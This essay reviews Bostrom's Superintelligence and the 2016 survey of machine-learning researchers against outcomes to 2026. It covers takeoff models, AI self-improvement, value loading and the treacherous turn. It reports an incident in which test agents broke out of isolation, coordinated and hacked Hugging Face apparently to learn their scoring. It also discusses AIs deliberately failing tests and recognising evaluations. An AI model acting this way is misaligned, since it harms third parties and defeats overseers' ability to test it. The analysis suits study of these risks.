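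Scanning has improved greatly since then. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is a long way from a working emulation. The forecast for 2029 therefore looks likely to hold, but it is too early to judge the mid-century date.

Bostrom's main example of biological enhancement was embryo selection, in which parents having IVF use genetic tests to choose among their embryos. He estimated that, with complete information about the relevant common genes, choosing the best of two embryos would add 4.2 IQ points and choosing the best of ten would add 11.5. He estimated when this would affect society by adding up three delays: five to ten years to collect the genetic data, ten for many parents to adopt the method, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow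 up. The total is 35 to 45 years, which counted from 2014 gives 2049 to 2059.

Several American companies now offer embryo screening that includes a prediction of intelligence, so the first step happened roughly on time. These predictions are much weaker than in Bostrom's ideal case. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic data then available would add about 2.5 IQ points. Even if every parent began using a far better test today, the children would not start work until the mid-2040s. A breakthrough in genetics would therefore be unlikely to overturn Bostrom's forecast of no significant effect before mid-century, which depends mostly on how long people take to grow up.

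A more powerful technique would turn embryos' stem cells into eggs and sperm, producing several generations in a laboratory within a few years. Bostrom quoted an expert who thought that making human eggs and sperm this way might be "10 or even 50 years in the future". Nobody has yet had a child by this method.

Brain implants have also developed much as Bostrom expected. He argued that healthy people would gain little from surgery, since they can already exchange information with a computer through their eyes and hands. Most people with implants have paralysis, Parkinson's disease or another serious condition.

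The last method Bostrom considered was to evolve intelligence inside a computer. He estimated that replaying the relevant evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed 3.39 × 10¹⁶. He wrote that even a century of further progress would not be enough, but at the rate he assumed, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, computers would reach the bottom of the range in 97 years and the top in 184. Shortcuts could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or of 10²⁵. Bostrom could not say which, and he concluded that the argument was no use for predicting a date.

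### What Bostrom has said since

Some reviewers thought Bostrom was predicting that superintelligence was close. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in September 2014, he objected that he had no strong opinion about the date. Leading researchers' 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 did not seem "entirely crazy" to him, but he thought it could come much sooner or very much later. A profile written for the Soho House magazine that year made human-level AI sound further off, reporting that the experts he had surveyed thought it could well arrive within fifty to sixty years, which would be 2064 to 2074. Those experts' median date was 2040, and the profile's range is close to the year by which they gave human-level AI a 90% chance.

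In 2014 Bostrom wrote that somebody could in principle program a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own design, on an ordinary personal computer. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would discover how to do so in the near future. In 2025 he said that one could no longer rule out a very short timeline. He evidently took early arrival more seriously by then, but the change was smaller than "no longer" suggests, because he had not ruled it out in 2014 either. Someone who thinks early arrival has a 2% chance and someone who thinks it has a 30% chance could both say that they can't rule it out, so the statement will be no easier to grade if superintelligence has not arrived by 2030.

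## What Superintelligence said about how AI would develop, and what happened

Most of *Superintelligence* is about what happens after machines reach roughly human-level intelligence. Bostrom argued that they would probably then quickly become superintelligent, and that the leading project might be able to take over the world. He also thought it would be very hard for programmers to give a machine human values, and that a machine with other values might behave well until nobody could stop it. AI has not reached the level at which most of these claims apply, so nobody can test them yet. But events since 2014 have tested some of his claims about weaker systems.

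| Claim | Only about AI at human level or above? | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting from human level to superintelligence is more likely to take minutes to years than decades | Yes | Not yet testable |
| AI might pass from below the dullest human to above Einstein in about a month | No | Looks wrong |
| The leading project may gain a decisive strategic advantage | Yes | Not yet testable |
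| AI research needs only a personal computer, so it is hard to monitor | No | Wrong for the leading systems |
| Programmers cannot write out human values in full as code | No | Correct so far |
| A superintelligence could understand what people meant and not care | Yes | Not yet testable |
| AI with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and protect itself | Mostly | Limited early evidence |
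| An unfriendly AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to win | Yes | Not yet testable |

### How fast AI would improve

Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has modern information sources and tools, and ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was possible, but a fast or moderate one more likely. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he had suggested that the transition might take days rather than years.

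His argument rests on a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate at which the system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

If both O and R are constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every month. This changes once the AI does the work. Suppose that recalcitrance stays at a constant k, and that the AI supplies all the effort and puts its whole intelligence into improving itself, so that O = I. Then

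dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k)

where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69k. If k is 12 months, for example, intelligence doubles every 8.3 months.

Bostrom also worked through a faster-growing case, in which the system becomes easier to improve as it gets smarter (R = 1/I). While people supply a constant effort c, dI/dt = cI, and he chose c so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. At the "crossover", the AI begins to contribute more than people do. Total effort is now c + I, so the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. In the formula, intelligence then goes to infinity, although a real system would run into physical limits first.

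The speed of improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI becomes more intelligent. If each improvement makes the next one proportionally harder, so that R = kI, the two I's cancel and dI/dt = 1/k. The AI then improves at a constant rate, even though it does all the work of improving itself. Bostrom acknowledged that his equation was qualitative until someone specified how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. Nobody has done so in a way that most researchers accept.

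### Why Bostrom expected improvement to be easy

One reason was what he called an overhang, a stock of resources that a new human-level AI could use at once. He imagined a machine that read as well as a ten-year-old but far faster. Within weeks it could master the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent.

Language models developed in the opposite order. Developers trained them on much of the internet long before they could do most human jobs, and that training is a large part of why they became capable. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, had objected that the overhangs seemed to have been used up already and were one-off gains anyway. That objection now looks right for written content.

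The book's claims about computing power are harder to judge. Bostrom warned that if the first human-level AI came from a large project using expensive supercomputers, its owners could not cheaply give it a thousand times more computing power. The leading AI companies are in roughly that position. But the computers a company uses to train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it, so some of the overhang Bostrom described would still exist.

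Bostrom also thought people might fail to notice how close AI was. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on a scale that includes all possible minds. AI might therefore seem stupid for decades and then cross the whole human range in a month or so. AI hasn't crossed it that quickly. More than three years after GPT-4's release, AI systems are still better than experts at some tasks and worse than a new employee at others. Go programs, too, took about four years to get from strong amateur to champion.

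Bostrom's own version was more careful. He wrote that AI would almost certainly take longer to reach the level of the village idiot than to go from there to well beyond any human. AI researchers needed more than sixty years to build GPT-4, so even if GPT-4 reached that level, his claim can't be proved wrong for decades.

### Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development

Several researchers doubted the argument from the start. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) described three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that growing complexity might limit AI, as it limits human intelligence. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve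 much faster. In *Superintelligence 6* she set out Bostrom's argument step by step and said she did not think it held.

For years this dispute was almost entirely theoretical, but Anthropic, an AI company that uses its Claude models in its own research, has now published some evidence. Its September 2026 R&D Automation Index estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

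The index's steep rise over six months does not by itself show that an explosion has started, because the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

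The two findings fit together. If AI takes over a share p of a job and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

With p = 0.26, the speedup is only 1.35 times, and doubling the speed would require p = 0.5. The calculation is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some tasks take far longer than others. But Anthropic has already seen this effect, which is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

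*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what Bostrom's equation left open. It models AI progress as a set of feedback loops and shows that whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities in each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. As an invented example, suppose 10% better AI raises research output by 5%, and 10% more research output makes AI 8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. An initial gain of 10% then leads to a further gain of about 4%, then 1.6%, and the effect dies away. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

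Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. The researchers also distinguish narrow from broad abilities, because AI might get better at research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Discussing evidence like Anthropic's index, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI's growing role in research does not by itself show that each improvement is helping to produce the next.

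The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarised three possible futures that Anthropic has described. Progress could stall, AI could make research far more productive while people still choose its direction, or AI could take over the whole process. Anthropic believes it is on the second path.

None of this refutes Bostrom, because he places the fastest growth after the crossover. In his example of an explosive takeoff, intelligence doubles every 18 months until AI begins to contribute substantially, so an observer looking only at past growth would get little warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 scenario relies on a similar argument. The evidence does count against the claim that a fast takeoff began with GPT-4. Such a takeoff would be three and a half years old and still unfinished, which is already too long to be fast.

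### Whether one project would pull ahead of the rest

Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let one project achieve complete world domination. Whether a project gets one depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. To estimate the gap, he looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite. The second superpower to develop each technology did so 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months after the first. If AI projects are similarly spaced, a takeoff that lasts days would end before the second project began its own, while one that lasts decades would involve many projects at once.

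A moderate takeoff is the difficult case. Bostrom imagined two projects that start their takeoffs six months apart, each needing nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover, so a gap that mattered little at the start has become enormous.

In 2026 the leading companies are much closer together than that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found that the company with the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. Companies held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch also found that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

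Other measures also show a crowded field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open models, had 1,424, and people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. But the best closed model was 3.3% ahead of the best open one, up from 0.5% in August 2024, so open models have not been closing the gap steadily.

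These figures favour Hanson's view that innovation in AI is spread too widely for one project to get far ahead of the others, but they may understate the leaders' advantage. Leaderboard voters judge short answers, which are a poor measure of a model's ability to do research, and companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

The larger difficulty is that the figures describe the period before any takeoff. If they are applied to Bostrom's own example, a follower seven weeks behind would be about ten and a half months into its takeoff when the leader finished, past the crossover and close to finishing. Developers of open models, four months behind, would be at month eight and would not have reached the crossover. No one knows whether seven weeks would be enough for the leader to disable its rivals, though it would be more than enough if a takeoff lasted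 days.

*‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a critical review in the online magazine Quillette, objects that having such an advantage is different from using it. Its example is the United States, which did not try to conquer the world in 1945, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had only a handful of bombs at the time and might well have failed. It also concerns a country with an elected government, whereas Bostrom's main worry was that the machine itself would have the advantage, and the outcome would then depend on the machine's goals.

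Bostrom also wrote that AI research required only a personal computer, which would make it hard for governments to monitor. He left open whether the project that succeeded would be large or small. So far the most capable systems have come from companies with huge data centres, which are hard to hide. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff. No government has yet taken over a leading AI company. In 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general from the National Security Agency, to its board, which Quillette's reviewer sees as an early sign of official interest.

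### Whether a machine could be given human values

Bostrom called the task of giving a machine human values the value-loading problem. He thought it was hopeless to write out any plausible human value in full. For example, no programming language has a command for happiness, so a programmer who wants an AI to promote it has to define it in simpler terms, and eventually in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. People's own values seem simple to them, as seeing does, because the brain does the complicated work unconsciously.

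Bostrom argued that a short description of a goal would be dangerous too. If the goal is "make us smile", a superintelligence might paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. He called this perverse instantiation, meaning that the machine satisfies the words of a goal in a way its programmers never intended.

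Timing makes the problem harder. A machine that is still unintelligent may be unable to represent human values. If the programmers wait until it is superintelligent, it can represent those values, but it may resist attempts to change the goals it already has.

Language models seem to have solved part of this. Nobody wrote a definition of happiness for GPT-4, yet it could explain why nobody would want their face paralysed into a smile. In a 2023 post, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should change people's minds, especially those of writers at MIRI. In his view, they had treated specifying what people value in a form that a computer could use as a major difficulty. He argued that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person, and that a programmer could consult its judgement directly.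 Barnett did not claim that this made advanced AI safe, or that MIRI had predicted AI would be unable to understand people.

The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from having it. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty very well without being honest. Bostrom made the same distinction in 2014. He wrote that a superintelligence should easily come to understand human intentions, and that the difficulty was making it want to follow them. He imagined a reader objecting that the machine must know what its programmers meant, and replied that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". GPT-4's grasp of human intentions therefore doesn't contradict him.

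Barnett's point still counts against the book to some extent. Bostrom wanted programmers to give the AI the right motivation before it could fully represent human concepts, and he thought this made their task harder. Language models acquired a good grasp of those concepts while they were far too weak to resist retraining. Developers therefore have a period in which they can describe a value in ordinary English, train a model to act on it and see how it behaves. Bostrom did discuss holding an AI at a safe level of capability until it could represent the values its programmers wanted to give it, which he called motivational scaffolding, but he did not expect AI to develop this way by default.

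It is also uncertain whether the training gives a model the intended values. Developers reward a model for answers that people, or other models, rate highly, and it could earn those ratings either by adopting the intended values or by learning what raters like. Its behaviour would be nearly the same in both cases until it found a way to please raters that the developers would reject. Consulting GPT-4's judgement has a similar weakness, since a much more capable system might find plans that GPT-4 mistakenly rates highly.

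Quillette's reviewer thinks Bostrom started from a mistaken premise, because valuing depends on feeling and machines cannot yet value anything. The reviewer considers a reward function a poor imitation of the way a cat values food and warmth, and thinks Bostrom's talk of a machine's "will" treats a program as a person. The reviewer concedes that a machine without feelings could in theory still destroy humanity in pursuit of a goal, but doubts that it could value novelty or make real discoveries. That concession removes most of the objection, because Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that reliably selects actions leading to some result, and a chess program already does that without caring whether it wins.

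### Instrumental goals and the treacherous turn

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share several instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would still have a use for more computers. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Together, these claims imply that a superintelligence could be dangerous to people even if it had no hostility toward them.

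They also create a problem for testing. Developers might keep an AI in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and release it only if it behaves well. A friendly AI will behave well, but so will an unfriendly one clever enough to see that good behaviour gets it released. The unfriendly AI might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such an AI becomes strong enough to stop pretending.

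Tests cannot distinguish a safe AI system from an unsafe one that imitates it perfectly. Suppose that of 100 possible systems, 90 are safe, five are unsafe in ways that tests would reveal, and five are unsafe but imitate a safe system perfectly. Ninety-five would pass every test, and 90 of those are safe, so a system that passes has about a 95% chance of being safe. More tests of the same kind would not change that figure. Real imitation might be imperfect, in which case more varied tests would help.

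The closest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

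This supports part of what Bostrom wrote. Information about the scoring would help an agent score well, and the agents tried to get it by means their developers had not approved, attacking a company that had nothing to do with the test. A sandbox also failed to contain them. The incident is hard to reconcile with Quillette's claim that software has goals only because programmers put them there and that "what's missing is the seeking". OpenAI set the overall task, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

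It was not a treacherous turn, though, because the agents acted while they were weak instead of waiting until people were powerless to stop them. Investigators could also read their messages afterwards. METR's account gives no reason to think that the agents wanted to survive or gain power for its own sake. The test also required them to hack, so breaking into a computer system was much closer to their assigned task than it would have been for an agent booking flights, for example.

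Researchers have also found that AI models can often tell when they are being tested. A treacherous turn would require this ability, since a system cannot choose to behave well only during tests unless it can recognise them. The finding does not show that models have hidden aims, because an honest system might recognise a test too, but it does make good test results less reassuring.

Bostrom's scenario of how people might be misled about AI safety has held up less well, though he did not offer it as a forecast. In it, driverless vehicles and military robots became safer as they became smarter, until developers concluded that smarter AI was always safer and dismissed the remaining pessimists. That conclusion would be hard to draw in 2026, when some of the most capable agents have caused some of the most serious incidents. Developers have had warnings that the people in Bostrom's scenario did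 not get. But those warnings come from systems that failed to hide what they were doing, so they cannot show whether a much more capable system would also fail to hide it.

### The long period before superintelligence

Superintelligence barely covers the situation that followed, in which hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that are useful and widely sold but still unable to replace most workers. Bostrom did expect AI to spread through the economy before superintelligence, but his examples were mostly special-purpose systems, such as automated trains, cars and weapons. He discussed wages and unemployment at some length, but for a world where machines could already do people's jobs. Alex, who interviewed him in 2014, noted ten years later that the book had very little on short-term job losses or disruption in particular industries.

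Quillette's reviewer gives Bostrom more credit here, counting ChatGPT as an example of what Bostrom called an oracle, a system that answers questions, and OpenAI's custom GPTs of 2023 as genies, which carry out commands. The labels fit, but Bostrom used them mainly for ways of building a superintelligence safely. He was asking whether people could trust an oracle far more intelligent than themselves, which is a different problem from early ChatGPT's tendency to invent references.

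The omission matters to his other arguments. Sales of imperfect systems pay for the research and computers that produce better ones, so effort has grown enormously without any machine passing human level. Companies that sell access to their models also show rivals what is possible, which helps explain why companies' leads are so short. Safety researchers can now experiment on real systems, whereas Bostrom had to reason about machines nobody had built.

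Brundage had seen part of this in 2015. He pointed out that AI already affected billions of people every day, and that governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence arrived. He also thought the book had too few concrete proposals. For example, Bostrom urged AI projects to collaborate but did not explain how companies competing for customers could be persuaded to do so.

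## The forecasts of 2016: the first large survey of machine-learning researchers and its 32 milestones

Müller and Bostrom's poll combined four very different groups. In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues ran the first ESPAI, which surveyed a more clearly defined population, the researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. It asked about HLMI, full automation of labour, and 32 much narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. The dates forecast for many of those tasks have now passed.

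### Who answered, and what they were asked

Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied in May and June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, the team kept the survey to about 12 minutes, paid respondents and left its subject out of the invitation.

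*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. Non-respondents had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700) and had spent longer in the field (11 years against 9). These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because the paper found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

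Each person answered only some of the questions, including those on four tasks chosen at random from the 32. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys says this is why the number of answers to a question can look small even though hardly anyone skips one. The 2016 forecast date for each task therefore came from only a few dozen people.

The survey asked about dates in two ways. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A forecaster with consistent views would give matching answers to both forms of the question.

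For the 32 tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to, which makes some of the forecasts hard to grade.

### From three answers to one curve

The gamma curve that the researchers fitted to each person's three answers starts at 0% and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control it: the shape, which determines how the climb is spread out, and the scale, which stretches the curve over more or fewer years. When the shape is 2 and the scale is s, the chance that the event has happened within t years is

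1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. With a scale of 15, the formula gives 14%, 59% and 95%, which is too high at all three points. With a scale of 18, it gives 11%, 50% and 90%. The usual way to compare the two curves is to add up their squared errors, which come to 0.013 for the first and 0.00007 for the second. A computer tries many combinations of shape and scale and keeps the one with the smallest total. The fitted curve also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as about 30% within 20 years.

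The researchers combined the responses by averaging everyone's probability for each year. Suppose a second respondent expects everything to take five times as long as the first, and so gives HLMI a 50% chance within 150 years rather than 30. Their chances of HLMI within 20 years are about 2% and 30%, which average to 16%. The averaged probability reaches 50% after 61 years, much sooner than the 90-year midpoint of their two medians.

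The early part of an averaged curve therefore depends mostly on the respondents who expect HLMI soon. In the real survey, the averaged curve reached 10% after nine years, in 2025. But the median respondent who was asked for dates matching fixed probabilities put the 10% date 15 years away, and the median respondent who was asked for probabilities at fixed years gave only a 1% chance within ten years.

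The gamma curve also cannot represent a chance that HLMI never arrives, because it always approaches 100%. *Forecasting AI Progress* reanalysed the 2016 answers using the median shape and scale parameters instead of averaging the curves. This moved the 50% date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058, so the choice of average affects that date less than the wording of the question does.

### The dates for HLMI and full automation

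The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. It gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138, 122 years after the survey.

The survey's HLMI date is later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, partly because its definition is stricter. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain median answers, which show how much the form of the question mattered. People who received fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years. People who received fixed years gave it only a 30% chance within the same 40 years. (The researchers had meant to ask about 50 years, but made a typing error.)

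Asking about occupations had an even larger effect. Before the question on full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They gave full automation a median 0.01% chance within 20 years, compared with 10% for HLMI. Their median date for automating AI research was 50 years away, ten years later than for HLMI, although machines that beat people at every task would presumably beat them at AI research.

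Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task". Grace and colleagues later suggested other explanations. For example, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and some people may have answered the automation question as if it were about companies adopting machines. Whatever the reason, most respondents do not seem to have had a settled date in mind.

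The survey also found large differences between regions. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The two groups nearly agreed on truck driving, which both expected machines to master in a little over ten years. More than half of all respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, which suggests that many didn't know how much their forecasts differed.

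The respondents were more cautious than Bostrom about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within thirty.

When 49 of the original respondents answered again in 2019, their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. The group was so small that the change could be chance. In a separate 2017 survey, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a nearly identical question. The median dates were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, so the 2016 results were typical of the field.

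### Fourteen milestones ten years later

The table below covers 14 of the 32 tasks, selected by their forecast dates and not by their outcomes. It leaves out three tasks about recognising or reconstructing images. The other 29 fall into five kinds: language and sound, programming, mathematics and science, games, and physical work. For each kind, the table includes the two tasks with the earliest dates and the one with the latest, or all of them if there are three or fewer. The last row adds the occupation with the earliest date, which was not one of the 32 tasks.

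The 50% year comes from the combined forecast, and the chance by 2026 is the median answer from respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Patrick Levermore, for AI Impacts, and the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, had each already graded all 32 tasks in 2023.

| Kind | Milestone | 50% year | Chance by 2026 | Met by October 2026? | Evidence or dispute |
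|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Answer easily searchable questions better than an expert | 2023 | 50% | Yes, 2022 | ChatGPT, though its first version could not search the internet |
| Language | Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | 65% | Yes, 2022 | OpenAI's Whisper; both reviews agree |
| Language | Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | 1% | No | No known case |
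| Programming | Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | 50% | Yes, 2022 (disputed) | Both reviews accept it; a researcher at AI Impacts at first did not |
| Programming | Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 50% | Yes, 2021 (disputed) | OpenAI's Codex; the same researcher objected |
| Mathematics and science | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 20% | Unclear | Programs have recovered simple laws from data |
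| Mathematics and science | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 5% | Yes, 2025 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 |
| Mathematics and science | Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | 5% | Unclear | New proofs exist, but "routinely" is hard to judge |
| Games | Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 90% | Apparently not | Unmet in both reviews |
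| Games | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 70% | Yes, 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals |
| Games | Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 2034 | 10% | No | AlphaGo needed vastly more games |
| Physical | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Apparently not | Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but slowly |
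| Physical | Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 57.5% | Apparently not | Unmet in both reviews |
| Physical | Outrun the fastest people over 5 km in a city | 2028 | 30% | Yes, 2026 | A robot beat the half-marathon record |
| Occupation | Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | 50% | No | Driverless trucks work on a few routes |

The forecast for the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, had the largest error. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions to some of them. This objection is weaker now that systems have done equally well on new problems. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several AI systems earned perfect scores at the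 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2026.

The theorem-proving milestone is harder to judge. AI systems have proved results that were new to mathematicians, but the task also requires a system to choose the theorems, work without help and succeed routinely. Top journals often take a year or more to review a paper, so their decisions will lag behind what the systems can do. Even if AI does not meet this milestone until 2036, the median forecast will have been more than twenty years too late.

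Robots improved at running much more suddenly. In 2025, the winner of a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, an autonomous robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At its average speed, the robot would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people need more than 12 and a half.

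That performance was not typical of the robots in the race. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reported that only about 40% ran autonomously, one fell and another hit a barrier. Instrumentation.co.za's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026) described battery changes of about ten seconds. But the milestone requires only one fast robot, and its 5 km distance is less than a quarter of a half-marathon.

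### Where the verdicts are uncertain

Levermore counted ten tasks as met by February 2023 and Alexander counted eleven. Their published verdicts differ only on writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, which Alexander counted as met and Levermore did not. The survey's 50% date for that task was 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4, released the month after Levermore's cut-off, earned the top mark on an American high-school history exam that includes essays, so Alexander's verdict looks right.

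The Python task was to write an algorithm such as quicksort from a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The objection to the verdict is that Codex had learned from public code, which contains many copies of quicksort. The task's wording leaves unclear whether the restriction covers what a system learned beforehand or only what it receives when it does the task. Current models can write sorting programs for unusual requirements, so the dispute now affects the date of the milestone more than the verdict.

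The word "feasible" makes the Angry Birds forecast hard to judge. Researchers gave the milestone a 50% chance by 2019, and it still seems to be unmet, but no leading AI company appears to have made a serious attempt. If DeepMind could have done it within a year, the forecast was correct even though nobody built the program. That argument is less convincing for laundry, because several well-funded companies are trying to build robots that do housework.

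### How well the researchers did

Levermore scored the forecasts that had come due within about five and a half years of the survey. Their average Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.27) or to arrive one and a half times as fast (0.29). Shuffling the dates among the tasks also made it worse (0.31). The researchers therefore seem to have had some idea of both the overall speed of progress and the order in which the tasks would be achieved.

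His method was rough. For example, if respondents gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he treated the forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although a curve through those points would have given a higher figure. He also used only the answers from people who were given fixed probabilities, because the other group's ten-year forecasts were not yet due.

Those ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Twelve of the 14 tasks in the table have a reasonably clear outcome, and their average Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than always answering 50%. The Putnam and Angry Birds account for almost half the total error. If Angry Birds counts as feasible, the average improves to 0.25. The sample is also a harsher test than the full list would be, because it deliberately includes tasks with unusually early or late dates.

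Researchers were roughly right about how many tasks AI would master in ten years, but much less accurate about which ones. Their median ten-year chances for all 32 tasks add up to about 13 expected successes. Adding the essay, the Putnam and the race to Levermore's ten also gives 13. The true count is probably somewhat higher, since translation and computer-generated speech have both improved a great deal since 2023.

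Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts at first, finding that six were too early and six too late. He became more doubtful after seeing that respondents to the 2022 survey forecast the same tasks far less accurately, which suggested that the 2016 group had been partly lucky.

Among the tasks in the table, answering questions, transcribing speech and writing simple code came one to three years earlier than forecast, and the Putnam came 25 years earlier. Laundry is at least four years late and LEGO at least two. Levermore noticed the same pattern in 2023, when text and code were ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics were behind. But the robot race came about two years early. Robots have taken longer to learn to handle soft or small objects than to move quickly over a road.

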